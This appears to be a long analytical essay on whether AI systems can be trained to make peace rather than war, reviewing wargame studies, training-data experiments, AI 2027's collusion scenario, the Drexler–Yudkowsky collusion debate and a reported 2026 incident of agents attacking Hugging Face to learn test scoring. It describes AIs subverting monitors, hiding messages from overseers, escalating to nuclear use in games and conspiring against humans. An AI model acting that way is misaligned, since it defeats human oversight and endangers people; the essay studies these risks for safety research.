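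The instructions may explain other behavior too. Gemini often described its unpredictability as an advantage, and Payne had told the models that one of the leaders was unpredictable. Every game also ended with a winner, decided by knockout or by the final balance between the two sides. Conceding has little benefit in a game that can only be won or lost. The models' refusal to compromise would be more worrying if the game had rewarded a good settlement.

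Even so, these games suggest a risk in McCluskey's idea of making AIs more averse to conflict. GPT-5.2 showed restraint, and its opponents escalated because they learned that it would probably not respond. If only one developer trained its AI to avoid conflict, rivals who knew this might be more willing to attack. The AI would need to be open to a deal but still retaliate, as Claude Opus 4.6 does in the prisoner's dilemma.

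Playing against a copy of itself didn't do much to keep Claude from escalating. Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and the game was over by turn 7. That was a single game, but it is a reason not to assume that similar AIs will get along.

A later benchmark, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), covers arms control as well as escalation. Arms control is closer to the kind of bargaining McCluskey hopes for.

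### Changing the training text

McCluskey worries about stories of hostile AIs and wants to add examples of cooperative ones. Tice and colleagues tested the effects of adding documents about well-behaved AIs and documents about badly behaved ones, which helps show whether avoiding the hostile stories or adding cooperative examples is more promising.

Researchers trained several versions of a small model and gave each version 4,174 questions with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Removing most text about AI from the training data cut misaligned choices from 45% to 31%. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs raised them to 51%, but only on questions for which the researchers had written matching documents.

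The good examples did reduce misaligned choices on questions without matching documents, from 40% to 6%. So bad examples may do some harm, but developers can gain more by adding good ones. The added documents made up only about 1% of the training text. Adding them at the end of training worked almost as well as including them throughout, so a company could use them to further train a model it already has.

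The effect also persisted after the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When the prompt asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version with good examples chose the misaligned answer 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary version. But the questions were about things like deceiving developers and avoiding shutdown, so the results don't show whether stories about AIs that share power would make a model less likely to attack a rival.

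Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested the effect more severely in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter based on fairness, and another described clerks who hire the cheapest crew. They trained models on one of these sets, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 assignments in which both motives led to the same choice, and finally tested them on cases where the motives conflicted.

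Their largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, had read 190 million tokens about the charter (a token is a word or part of one) and followed it in 90% of the test cases. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples changed to favor the cheapest crew. After that, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had read more than 2,000 times as much text about the charter as those 164 examples contained.

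This is a serious problem for McCluskey's plan to add documents. Companies will train their AIs to win customers, negotiate good prices and beat competitors. If even a few percent of that training rewards an AI for getting the better of other AIs, it might undo the effect of a large number of stories about moral parliaments.

The developer might not notice that the model had stopped following the charter, because in ordinary conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before. McCluskey himself suspects that current AIs may sound willing to compromise more out of sycophancy than benevolence.

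Before the researchers changed the 164 examples, the model followed the charter even when the charter's choice of crew became much more expensive. Afterwards, it became more likely to abandon the charter as the price rose. If an AI's preference for peace weakened in the same way, it would be least useful when the AI had the most to gain from war.

The experiment also tested whether a model follows rules that it has read about but that developers haven't demonstrated in training. McCluskey's measures would have to work without demonstrations, because developers can't let an AI practice a real decision about conquering the world. Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules during fine-tuning. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time if it had read about the charter and 19% if it hadn't. The gain was smaller when the documents only described the two rules and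 gave no examples of AIs following them. McCluskey therefore seems right to supply examples, but even with them the model broke the rules almost half the time.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, also weakened the effect. With ordinary fine-tuning on examples, reading about the charter made another model 34% more likely to follow it. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the difference was only 8%. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then hired the cheapest crew.

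Baines and colleagues cite conflicting results from the companies. Researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tend to disappear when a model learns to reason, while researchers at Anthropic found that they can last through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues also think that the companies probably have better methods than they have published. Most of Baines and colleagues' own results come from a single training run per condition.

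As a possible remedy, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes writing the desired character into the training text from the beginning, on the grounds that later training can erode alignment added late. However, Tice and colleagues found only a small advantage in starting early. After later training, their model chose the misaligned answer 13.2% of the time if it had seen good examples throughout and 15.2% if it had seen them only at the end.

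### Training models together

McCluskey's other main idea is to train AIs alongside other AIs. The evidence here is more encouraging, although the models are small.

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used a method called Advantage Alignment to train a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, to play social dilemmas. They repeated the training eight times and played 256 games with each resulting model. The trained model cooperated with itself and with a player who always cooperated, but defected against one who always defected. In another game, it cooperated with cooperative models trained by a different method, and selfish models couldn't exploit it.

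This is nearly the disposition that McCluskey needs, because players with it make peace with willing partners without inviting attack from others. But all the trained players started as the same Qwen model, so cooperation between the AIs of rival companies would be a harder test.

Training with varied partners may help with that. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against many kinds of players. The agents learned to adapt to each player during a game, and this led them to cooperate. Earlier methods often required researchers to build in assumptions about how the other player learns, which nobody could do reliably for a rival's secret AI.

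*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that strategically risk-averse agents collaborated reliably with partners they had never met, including in one task for language models. These agents prepare for their partners to behave unexpectedly, which is different from the risk aversion that McCluskey hopes will lead AIs to compromise. This preparation makes an agent dependable in a shared task, but in a struggle for control it could lead the AI to strike first, as ordinary risk aversion could.

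### From games to a struggle for control

All of these experiments have much lower stakes than a war. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) varied the stakes by multiplying every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number. But larger numbers in a prompt don't give the model anything more to lose. Multiplication also leaves the relative temptation to defect unchanged, whereas a chance to control the world would increase it greatly. The experiment by Baines and colleagues imitates this better, though still very mildly, by varying how much models lose by following the charter.

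Role-play makes the results hard to interpret. A model that plays the leader of a nuclear power may be writing what it expects such a character to do in a thriller. People who play ruthless generals in board games aren't usually dangerous, and a model that launches missiles in a game may not be either. Cooperative play might be an equally poor guide to real behavior, since models' training data includes a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Vallinder and Hughes point out that some games may be more common in one model's training data than in another's.

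The results can still be informative even though the models are playing a part, because an AI assistant is also a character that a model has learned to play. If a future AI commands real systems through text, its real decisions may come from the same habits as its fictional ones.

The wording of the prompt also strongly affects cooperation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperated about 31 percentage points more often when the prompt described a game as sharing between friends than when it described the same game as business. This estimate is based on cooperation rates that other researchers had published for three models and four games. Kundu and colleagues similarly found that some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarities.

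If training makes an AI 10 points more cooperative, a change of wording could easily cancel the gain. In a real crisis, the AI's developers wouldn't control the wording. Much of what it read might come from its rival, which could word its messages to make the AI hesitate or panic.

Another problem is that models may recognize that they are being tested. The prompts in these experiments do little to hide that the situation is artificial, and Affonso's begins by telling the model that it is playing a game. Recognizing the test could bias the results in either direction. A harmless model might attack because it knows nobody will be hurt, while a misaligned one might cooperate because it expects that its developers are watching.

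Asking models about their intentions isn't a good substitute. Baines and colleagues mention a model that researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained to seek rewards. It took destructive actions to get them, but in conversation it seemed no different from an ordinary model.

### What good evidence would look like

In a convincing test, the developer would take two copies of a leading model, apply one of McCluskey's measures to one copy, and then finish training both in the usual way, including any tasks that reward beating competitors. Comparing the two copies would show whether the measure's effect lasts through later training.

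Both copies would then do long, realistic jobs in a sealed computer environment, with no mention of a game. Shortly before another company's AI overtook it, each copy would find a chance to disable that AI permanently. The copy could also offer a deal. The researchers would vary the wording, the deadline and the size of the prize, and would sometimes make the rival hostile.

Suppose the ordinary copy attacks in 40% of cases and the treated copy in 10%. If the gap stays near 30 points when the prize becomes ten times larger and the deadline approaches, that would be good evidence that the measure works. If the gap disappears as the prize grows, the measure reduces attacks only when the stakes are low and does little to prevent a war. The treated copy should also still defend itself when a rival attacks.

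Researchers have tested most of these elements separately. Baines and colleagues varied the later stages of training and how much a model gave up by behaving well, Payne used deadlines, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies* included hostile partners. Outside researchers could combine these elements in experiments on models with published weights, but they would have to guess how the leading companies handle the later stages of training for their own models.

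## When cooperation between AIs harms people

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a story. In its "race" ending, the leading AIs of the United States and China make a deal instead of going to war with each other, and nearly everyone dies afterwards.

The American AI, Agent-5, runs at a fictional company called OpenBrain, and by 2028 it has secretly subverted the system meant to monitor it. Only its weaker Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, understands this, because it would do the same given the chance. The two AIs are misaligned in somewhat different ways, so they have no natural loyalty to each other, but they agree to support each other's interests against humans.

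Agent-5 then persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments give their AIs factories, robots and weapons. The AIs don't want to fight each other, so in 2029 they propose a peace treaty under which a new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Humans believe Consensus-1 wants both countries to flourish, but it serves the two AIs that designed it. Consensus-1 has no rival, so it can wait until it is sure of winning. In 2030 it kills almost everyone because people are in the way of its expansion.

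In the story that prompted McCluskey's proposal, people die because the leading AI fears its rivals, and a deal might have saved them. The two AIs in *AI 2027* negotiate instead of fighting, but this only delays people's deaths, because neither AI cares enough about them to spare them.

The deal also does harm by giving DeepCent-2 a good reason to keep quiet about Agent-5. DeepCent-2 knows that Agent-5 is misaligned, and it could tell someone. China's leader would probably have listened, because a few months earlier he was frightened enough of misalignment to offer large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development.

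### How the deal could hold

A merger between AIs is risky while it is under way, because each would like the other to disarm first. *AI 2027* suggests avoiding this by having both sides replace their old AIs with the new one gradually, at the same pace, while watching each other.

Suppose each side has 100 data centers. Once 30 on each side have switched to the new AI, a side that breaks the deal keeps only 70 and has to fight the 30 it has lost as well as its rival's 100. Fighting 70 against 130 is worse than the 100 against 100 it started with, so it gains nothing by joining the deal and cheating later. Either side could hide a few data centers, but most of its infrastructure would soon be running an AI that is bound to look for them.

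This could work between unequal rivals too. If one side has 200 data centers and the other has 100, the stronger side can still outmatch everyone else until a quarter of the data centers have switched. But its advantage shrinks with every step, so the weaker side is no worse off than if it had refused to begin. Getting the stronger side to agree is harder. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, finds the cooperation between Agent-5 and its Chinese rival implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiation is difficult. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a follow-up scenario, the rivals are more evenly matched, which would give the leader more reason to bargain.

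The scheme also requires the AIs to know how to build a superintelligence that reliably obeys a treaty. *AI 2027* treats this as impossible today but easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligence. AIs in the middle period might not have solved alignment yet, in which case they would have trouble making a lasting peace or conspiracy.

### Why misaligned AIs might side with each other

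Some people hope to control misaligned AIs by having them supervise one another. If the AIs' goals conflict with one another as well as with ours, perhaps each would report the others. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that they would probably conspire instead.

One argument is that superintelligent AIs should become better at predicting each other as they improve, because there are fewer ways to reason well than to reason badly. The essay compares them to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same alibi without discussing it. A third criminal, whom they don't know well, tells a different story and looks guilty, even though nobody meant to harm him. Humans would be in his position because they couldn't predict the AIs well enough to join an unspoken deal, and the AIs might not be able to predict them either.

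The AIs could also agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, much like Consensus-1. People couldn't safely join this agreement because they wouldn't know how to check whether the successor had human values. An AI that had solved that problem could give us the solution, but it would have a reason to withhold it, because it would then have to share the universe with one more party. If humans forbade the AIs to make deals, the AIs might negotiate through messages hidden in ordinary text or code.

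The essay makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on any of this. Powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker groups together, because they can negotiate with each other faster than with the weak.

Suppose two rival colonial powers want a tribe's land. The tribe makes a reasonable offer to help one of them cheat the other in return for protection. But the colonizers meet each other far more often than either meets the tribe. At one of these meetings, the power that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in another dispute. Its rival works out the tribe's plan and makes a better offer, and the tribe gets nothing.

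Colonial powers sometimes united against local peoples, but they also fought each other and took local allies, as Britain and France did in North America. Those allies seldom did well in the long run.

A reader of the essay objected that some of the AIs would probably be partly aligned. Because these AIs would all care about people, they could form a natural coalition with humanity, while the misaligned AIs would have only a temporary alliance, like Germany and Japan in the Second World War. This is a good objection if several AIs are partly aligned and can recognize one another. It doesn't apply to the case the essay describes, where none of the AIs cares about people.

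Even an AI that doesn't care about us might refuse to join a conspiracy if humans offered it something better. Suppose one AI offers another half the universe for helping it take over. The plot has a 60% chance of success, and the second AI thinks there is a 50% chance that its partner would keep the promise afterwards. The offer is worth 0.6 × 0.5 × 50% = 15% of the universe. If humans offer 20% for exposing the plot, and the second AI is 90% sure that they will keep their word, their offer is worth 18%, so it should tell them.

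Now suppose the AIs find a way to inspect each other, and one AI's confidence that its partner will keep its promise rises from 50% to 90%. The plot is then worth 27%, so the AI joins. Inspection is one of the main hopes for preventing war between AIs, but it would also help them keep a deal against us.

### Drexler and Yudkowsky on preventing collusion

Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people in AI safety have given up on a promising approach because they assume superintelligent AIs will always collude. The approach is to have many AIs answer questions, including how to make AI safe, and check each other's answers. He argues that developers can choose conditions in which collusion is fragile.

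| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|
| there are few AIs | there are many |
| it can succeed without all of them | a single AI can expose it |
| they have similar histories and goals | they have different histories and opposed goals |
| they can communicate freely | developers limit who can communicate with whom |
| they deal with each other repeatedly | each makes a single decision |
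| they all know what situation they are in | each knows only what its own task requires |

Drexler thinks developers would often want the conditions on the right anyway, since using several different critics is a natural way to catch mistakes. He claims only that safe arrangements exist, not that every group of AIs would be safe, so an example of a bad arrangement doesn't refute him.

Involving more AIs makes a plot harder to keep secret only if they decide independently. Suppose a plot requires 20 AIs to keep quiet, and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.9 to the 20th power, or about 12%. If they are copies that always make the same choice, the chance is still 90%. Drexler accepts that copies must be treated as a single source of information for some purposes.

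Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that AIs much smarter than us would see that they could all do better by cooperating, and would find a way to do so. Each could simulate the others and cooperate with those that seemed likely to cooperate in return. In the terms of the example, he expects their choices to be highly correlated even if they aren't copies of one another.

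Several people then argued about whether conflicting goals would prevent this. One said that two AIs with different plans for the universe are bound to be enemies in the end, so either might ally with humans against the other. A commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, answered that the AIs would still rather remove the humans and flip a coin for the universe than let the humans switch them both off. If winning the universe is worth 1 to an AI and anything else is worth 0, the coin flip is worth 0.5 and being switched off is worth 0.

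The exception is an AI that hates to see its rival win. If the rival's victory is worth −1 to it, the coin flip is worth 0, the same as being switched off, so it has no reason to join the plot. Spite would therefore make collusion less likely, although it makes war more likely. This is a drawback of the Center on Long-Term Risk's proposal to avoid training spiteful AIs, but probably not a good reason to want them, since a spiteful AI might hate us as well.

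Yudkowsky conceded that he had no formal proof, and that fairly weak AIs might fail to cooperate. He asked how anyone would use these weak AIs to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that they could help design and build strong defenses before the dangerous AIs arrived. Yudkowsky would rather build one AI that thinks only about a narrow engineering problem, because AIs that watch each other for deception have to become good at thinking about deception.

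In *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, McCluskey compares our position among cooperating AIs to that of cats among humans. Cats are good at getting individual humans to feed them, but they can do nothing about the veterinarians and social pressure that lead humans to spay them. He thinks the burden of Drexler's measures is manageable, but that ordinary software developers won't accept it unless concern about collusion is widespread. He gives a 50% chance that Drexler's ideas will buy enough time to find a more stable solution.

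Drexler's measures suit a developer who controls all the AIs and decides which of them can communicate. Nobody would have that control in a struggle between the United States and China. The AIs' different histories and goals would make collusion harder, but it would be easier because there would be few of them, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and they would all know what was at stake.

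### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that some of the agents had risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

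The incident shows that AIs can cooperate on a large scale against their developer's wishes, and that they can communicate even when the developer intends to keep them apart. The second point weakens Drexler's argument, because limited communication is one of his main conditions.

However, this is weak evidence about how rival AIs would behave. The agents were all OpenAI models working on the same set of tests, and those that cheated had the same goal, a passing score. One agent's success didn't hurt the others, and they had nothing to divide among themselves. Wijk and colleagues think the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test was scored, so it is also weak evidence about whether AIs want power.

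*Brief independent investigation* describes one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. An agent like this might have been enough to stop a plot in an arrangement where any single AI could expose it, but here its refusal did not affect the others.

### Peace without secrecy

McCluskey finds it odd that so much discussion of AI safety assumes collusion between AIs is bad. He thinks we should suppress it only when we are checking whether an AI is deceiving us about something important, and should want AIs to cooperate in almost all other situations. He suspects his focus differs from other people's partly because they are thinking of later, more rational AIs, whose willingness to cooperate our training can hardly affect.

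He also suggests that the danger may be limited, because the methods for detecting deception don't depend very much on whether AIs cooperate. But he admits that cooperating AIs might steer humans away from the right methods, and he is unsure how much this matters.

His exception may be very large. Companies already use AIs to check other AIs, and a company with millions of agents can hardly check them any other way. In *AI 2027*, older models constantly monitor Agent-5, and one of them is colluding with it. If every AI is always either checking or being checked, the exception covers almost every case. One commenter on McCluskey's post warned that coordination could let millions of agents act as one, so humans would face a sudden coup instead of problems they could have handled one at a time.

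Developers might do better to train an AI to compromise with rivals but also to tell its overseers about every deal it makes or is offered. DeepCent-2 would then have reported its agreement with Agent-5, and Chinese leaders would have learned that both AIs were misaligned.

Making the text of a deal public wouldn't be enough. The treaty that created Consensus-1 was public and promised good things to everyone, and international monitors watched the old AI being replaced, but the humans couldn't tell what the new AI's goals were. An AI that reports a deal also has to explain honestly what the deal will do.

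Honesty can also prevent peace. If two AIs agree on a ceasefire and report it, their governments may reject it because each government still hopes to win. If the AIs kept the ceasefire secret, they might save many lives. But developers can't easily train an AI to deceive its overseers only when this is good for humanity, and a misaligned AI would have its own idea of when that was. It seems better to lose some peace deals than to teach AIs that they may make them in secret.

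### What developers' rules can do

A developer that wanted such a rule could put it in a document like *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). That document describes the values and behavior that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and it plays a central part in Claude's training. Anthropic says in *Claude's new constitution* that the document is the final authority and that any other training or instruction should be consistent with it.

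Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the constitution doesn't explicitly discuss functional decision theory, under which an agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would be best. Two AIs that reason this way could make the unspoken deals that McCluskey would like to encourage. These deals are the hardest to reconcile with a rule against secrecy, because the AIs never exchange a message that an overseer could read.

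Anthropic says that publishing Claude's constitution lets people tell which of Claude's behaviors are intended. A published rule that Claude must report every secret offer of a deal to its overseers could also give rivals less reason to make one.

They would have to believe that Claude followed the rule, and the July incident gives some reason for doubt. Many of the agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside the scope of their tasks but joined in anyway.

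### Can training separate the two kinds of cooperation?

McCluskey expects that making AIs cooperate only in the right situations would be harder than making them more cooperative in general.

| What another AI proposes | What the AI should do |
|---|---|
| A ceasefire, with inspections that both owners can watch | Negotiate, and report the terms |
| Silence about a fault that auditors are looking for | Refuse, and tell the auditors |
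| A lenient review in return for a favor | Refuse, and tell the overseers |
| A ceasefire that both AIs would hide from their owners | Tell the owners, even if they may reject it |

In the last case, the AI's habit of compromising conflicts with its habit of reporting. Training that strengthens only the first habit may make the AI more willing to accept the hidden ceasefire, and perhaps the silence and the lenient review too.

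No experiment has settled whether training AIs to cooperate with each other would also make them more willing to collude against people. The cooperation games that researchers have given language models mostly reward cooperation between the players and include no third party whom it might harm. Researchers could add an overseer who loses if the players hide something. Suppose that training raised the share of open deals that a model accepted from 40% to 70%. If the model accepted 5% of secret deals both before and after, the training would have increased open cooperation without increasing secret cooperation. If its acceptance of secret deals rose to 20%, developers would have to ask whether the added risk of takeover outweighed the benefit of preventing wars. Even a small rise might add enough risk to outweigh that benefit.

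Even if training did separate them, the separation could be fragile. If companies rewarded their AIs for finishing tasks, and reporting deals slowed the AIs down, a rule about reporting could fail as the charter did in the experiment by Baines and colleagues.

Some of McCluskey's measures would help conspirators more than others would. Stories about AIs that merge their utility functions nearly describe how Consensus-1 came about, and leave humans out. A moral parliament is safer if some of its delegates represent people. Telling AIs that they resemble each other would make them more willing to trust fellow conspirators as well as former enemies.

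Risk aversion looks better, because it can lead an AI to expose a plot it would otherwise join. In the example where inspection made the plot worth 27% of the universe and the humans' offer was worth 18%, an AI with no risk aversion joined the plot. Suppose instead that the AI values resources in proportion to their square root. The plot has a 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% chance of giving it half the universe, which is worth 0.54 × √0.5 = 0.38. The humans' offer is worth 0.9 × √0.2 = 0.40, so this AI exposes the plot. The margin is small, and the AI would join if it were only 80% sure, rather than 90%, that humans would keep their word.

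## Proposals that change the balance of power instead of the AIs

An AI that wants to attack its rivals still needs to be able to win. Governments and companies can affect its chances of winning without changing its goals. For instance, they can alter how far apart the rivals are, how well each can defend itself, or what happens to a side that gets too far ahead.

### The polarity problem

In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligence will end up controlling the future or several will share it. Their simplest model has a leading AI and one rival, and the result depends on three lengths of time:

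- the attack time, which the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack
- the defense time, which the rival needs to plan and put up a defense
- the lag, which is how far the rival's development is behind the leader's.

The leader attacks as soon as it can, and its attack permanently disables any rival that hasn't finished its defense. So the leader wins if

attack time < lag + defense time

Suppose the attack takes 100 days, the lag is 51 days and the defense takes 50 days. The rival's defense is ready on day 101, one day too late. Now suppose both AIs have fewer resources, so attacking and defending each take 50% longer.

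| | Normal resources | Scarce resources |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's attack is ready | day 100 | day 150 |
| Rival's defense is ready | day 51 + 50 = 101 | day 51 + 75 = 126 |
| Result | the leader eliminates its rival | the rival survives |

Scarcity protects the rival here only because attacking takes longer than defending. If defending took longer, the leader would win even against a rival that started on the same day, and scarcity would widen the leader's margin.

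Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think defending may well take longer than attacking, at least when neither side has invested much. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a system has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random, the chance that the defender has fixed the one the attacker found is 1%. A defender that finds 95 of the flaws would stop most such attacks, so heavy investment may favor defense.

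In another of their examples, the lag is probably months, attacks and defenses take days, and the leader has at least a 92% chance of being able to eliminate its rival. Leads on public tests have recently lasted up to about three months. If the real lag were three months, any attack that took less than that would succeed, however quickly the rival could defend itself.

In this model, it makes no difference whether AIs take a week or a year to become powerful, as long as both take the same time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that the pattern of growth matters. If AI takes nine months to reach the point where its growth speeds up, and three more to become strongly superintelligent, a project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the faster stage. The model can't represent this because it makes an attack's success depend only on timing, however unequal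 the two AIs are.

### When the leader would choose to attack

In a more realistic version, the leader attacks only if it expects to gain by it. Suppose that it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 40. If its chance of winning is p, it attacks when

p × 100 + (1 − p) × 40 > 60

which means whenever p is above 33%. If a failed attack were worth only 10 to it, it would need a 56% chance. If failure were no worse than peace, it would attack on any chance of success.

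Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein propose several ways to make it less likely that one AI eliminates the others.

| Proposal | How it would help | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Find and fix security flaws in advance | Rivals can defend themselves sooner | It may be expensive |
| Have more AI projects | The gaps between them shrink | Humans have more dangerous AIs to prevent or detect |
| Limit AIs' resources | Attacks take longer | Defenses take longer too |
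| Make AIs more varied | An attacker needs a different plan for each rival | Methods of alignment may not carry over from one AI to another |
| Make failed attacks costlier, for example through lost trade | Attacking becomes a worse gamble | An AI that expects to win may not care |
| Keep AIs unsure how strong their rivals are and who is ahead | They are less confident of winning | It makes bargaining harder |

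They also suggest giving AIs bounded goals, so that the AIs would gain little more from controlling everything than from sharing it. Like McCluskey's measures, this would change the AIs themselves.

Uncertainty about who is ahead can greatly lower an AI's estimate of its chance of winning a war. Suppose an AI thinks it would win 80% of the time if it were ahead and never if it were behind. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of being ahead, it should estimate its chance of winning at 40%. It also has to worry that while it prepares an attack instead of a defense, a rival that is actually ahead will attack it. More rivals lower its chance of winning further, because it has to defeat all of them.

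But the bargaining model implies that we should reduce AIs' uncertainty, because in that model rivals who disagree about the odds of winning may fight when they could have made a deal. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge this conflict and assume that the AIs cannot make deals and keep them, in which case ignorance can only make an attacker more cautious. We should want AIs to know each other's strength if they will be able to bargain and hide it otherwise, but nobody knows yet which policy would be right.

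The model also measures how many powers survive, not how many people. A failed attack leaves several AIs in power, so it counts as a good outcome even if it killed a billion people. A better defense could turn a quick victory into a long war. Defenses are most useful for preventing deaths when they are clearly strong enough to deter the leader from attacking.

### Are several powers safer than one?

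Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein want several AIs to survive because they think this is usually safer for humans. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned. If a single AI wins, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, but if there are many AIs, about 10% of them will be. Humans might then survive as members of a coalition, as small states sometimes do.

If each of ten AIs independently has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. One commenter on the paper doubted that the chances would be independent. If humanity understands alignment well, most AIs will probably be aligned, and if it doesn't, probably none will be, so exactly one friendly AI out of ten is unlikely. In the extreme case where either all ten are aligned or none are, the chance is 10%, the same as with one AI. A small aligned minority may also be too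 weak to protect us, especially if the other AIs form an alliance against humans.

The paper warns that several AIs could fight a long and pointless war in which humanity becomes a "civilian casualty." Its case for several powers therefore depends on how likely such a war is. Suppose that one AI would give humanity a 10% chance of survival and several AIs at peace would give it 40%. Several AIs would then be safer unless the chance of a war that kills everyone is above 75%. If peace among several AIs gave humanity only a 12% chance, a 17% chance of such a war would make the single AI safer.

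The case for a world with several powers is good if we expect some aligned AIs and a fairly stable peace, but poor if alignment tends to succeed or fail everywhere at once. Work that makes peace between AIs more likely would also make such a world a better goal.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to stop any country from getting far enough ahead to try for control. Their proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy*, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, is named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Knowing this, no state would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage and that the great powers are already in roughly this situation.

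*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the steps such a conflict could follow: cyberattacks, the poisoning of models, and in more extreme cases the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. A state may also sabotage a rival's project because it fears the resulting AI will be misaligned, even if it doesn't expect the rival to use the AI against it.

This could prevent a larger war. In the bargaining example, AI system B attacked A because A's chance of winning was about to rise from 60% to 90%. If B's government could cripple the data center that was training A's next version, A's chance would stay near 60% and the two sides could still make a deal. Sabotage doesn't require anyone to trust a promise. If sabotage also keeps every AI too weak to fight for control, the middle period never arrives.

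Mutual deterrence could also slow the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that it slows both sides, whereas racing states try to slow their rivals while speeding themselves up.

The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is meant to prevent. A government whose most important data center is burned down may retaliate against the attacker's data centers, and then against its power stations or missile sites, even if the attack was meant only as a limited measure to preserve the balance of power. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang keep physical attacks as a last resort, but *Against racing to AGI* questions whether the milder methods will keep working. If well-funded AI projects become very hard to hack, only the threat of missiles will be left, and carrying it out would risk nuclear war.

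Two of these proposals conflict. Fixing security flaws early would protect weaker AIs from a leading AI, but it would also rule out the mildest forms of sabotage. A government that wanted both would have to protect its data centers well enough to stop a rival's AI but not well enough to stop the rival's spies, which probably isn't possible if the spies use AI.

States may also misjudge when to act. AI progress is hard to measure from outside, so a rival might strike a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one. And a state can build a misaligned AI without obviously bidding for dominance. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes threats of sabotage as likely to be safer than an international arms race, but says they could still fail in this way.

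Even so, it might be worth accepting a somewhat greater risk of war between states to reduce the risk of a much deadlier one between AIs. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a war between AIs that kills all 8 billion people, or 400 million expected deaths. If deterrence cuts that chance to 2% but adds a 4% chance of a nuclear war that kills 2 billion, expected deaths fall to 160 + 80 = 240 million, even though some kind of war has become more likely. If deterrence instead added a 15% chance of nuclear war, expected deaths would rise to 460 million.

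### Slowing AI development

States could instead agree to slow AI development without threatening each other. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is about this kind of agreed slowdown. People usually want a slowdown to allow more time to make AI safe, and better alignment would prevent wars between misaligned AIs. How a slowdown would affect the balance of power between rivals is less obvious.

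In the bargaining model, slowing the shift in power can prevent an attack. B attacks if A's chance of winning will rise by more than 20 percentage points before they can bargain again. If A is gaining 30 points a month and they can bargain every month, halving that pace reduces the shift to 15 points, so B can wait instead of attacking.

In the polarity model, the same slowdown can be harmful. Suppose the leader's attack takes 100 days, the rival is 30 days behind and its defense takes 50 days. The rival is ready on day 80 and survives. If both sides develop AI at half the speed, the rival needs 60 days to make the same progress, so it is ready on day 110 and loses. This assumes that slower research doesn't also slow the attack, which might be wrong if limits on computing power cause the slowdown. But the example suggests that an agreement should leave rivals no further apart in time than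 they were, perhaps by having the leader pause first.

If only the leader pauses, the rival catches up. This makes the rival harder to eliminate, but closely matched rivals also create a middle period. An agreement to pause would therefore need to cover what happens when it ends, since several countries with equally advanced AI and no further limits would be in a dangerous position.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* argues that a government has to choose between opposite policies: secrecy, speed and large investments in military research if it wants to be the only power left, or transparency, inspections and trust if it wants several powers to coexist. The post gives rough chances of 17% for rule by one power, 25% for several powers and 58% for an existential catastrophe. Racing also makes an ordinary war more likely, and Rendall and colleagues think it could turn a crisis over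 Taiwan into one.

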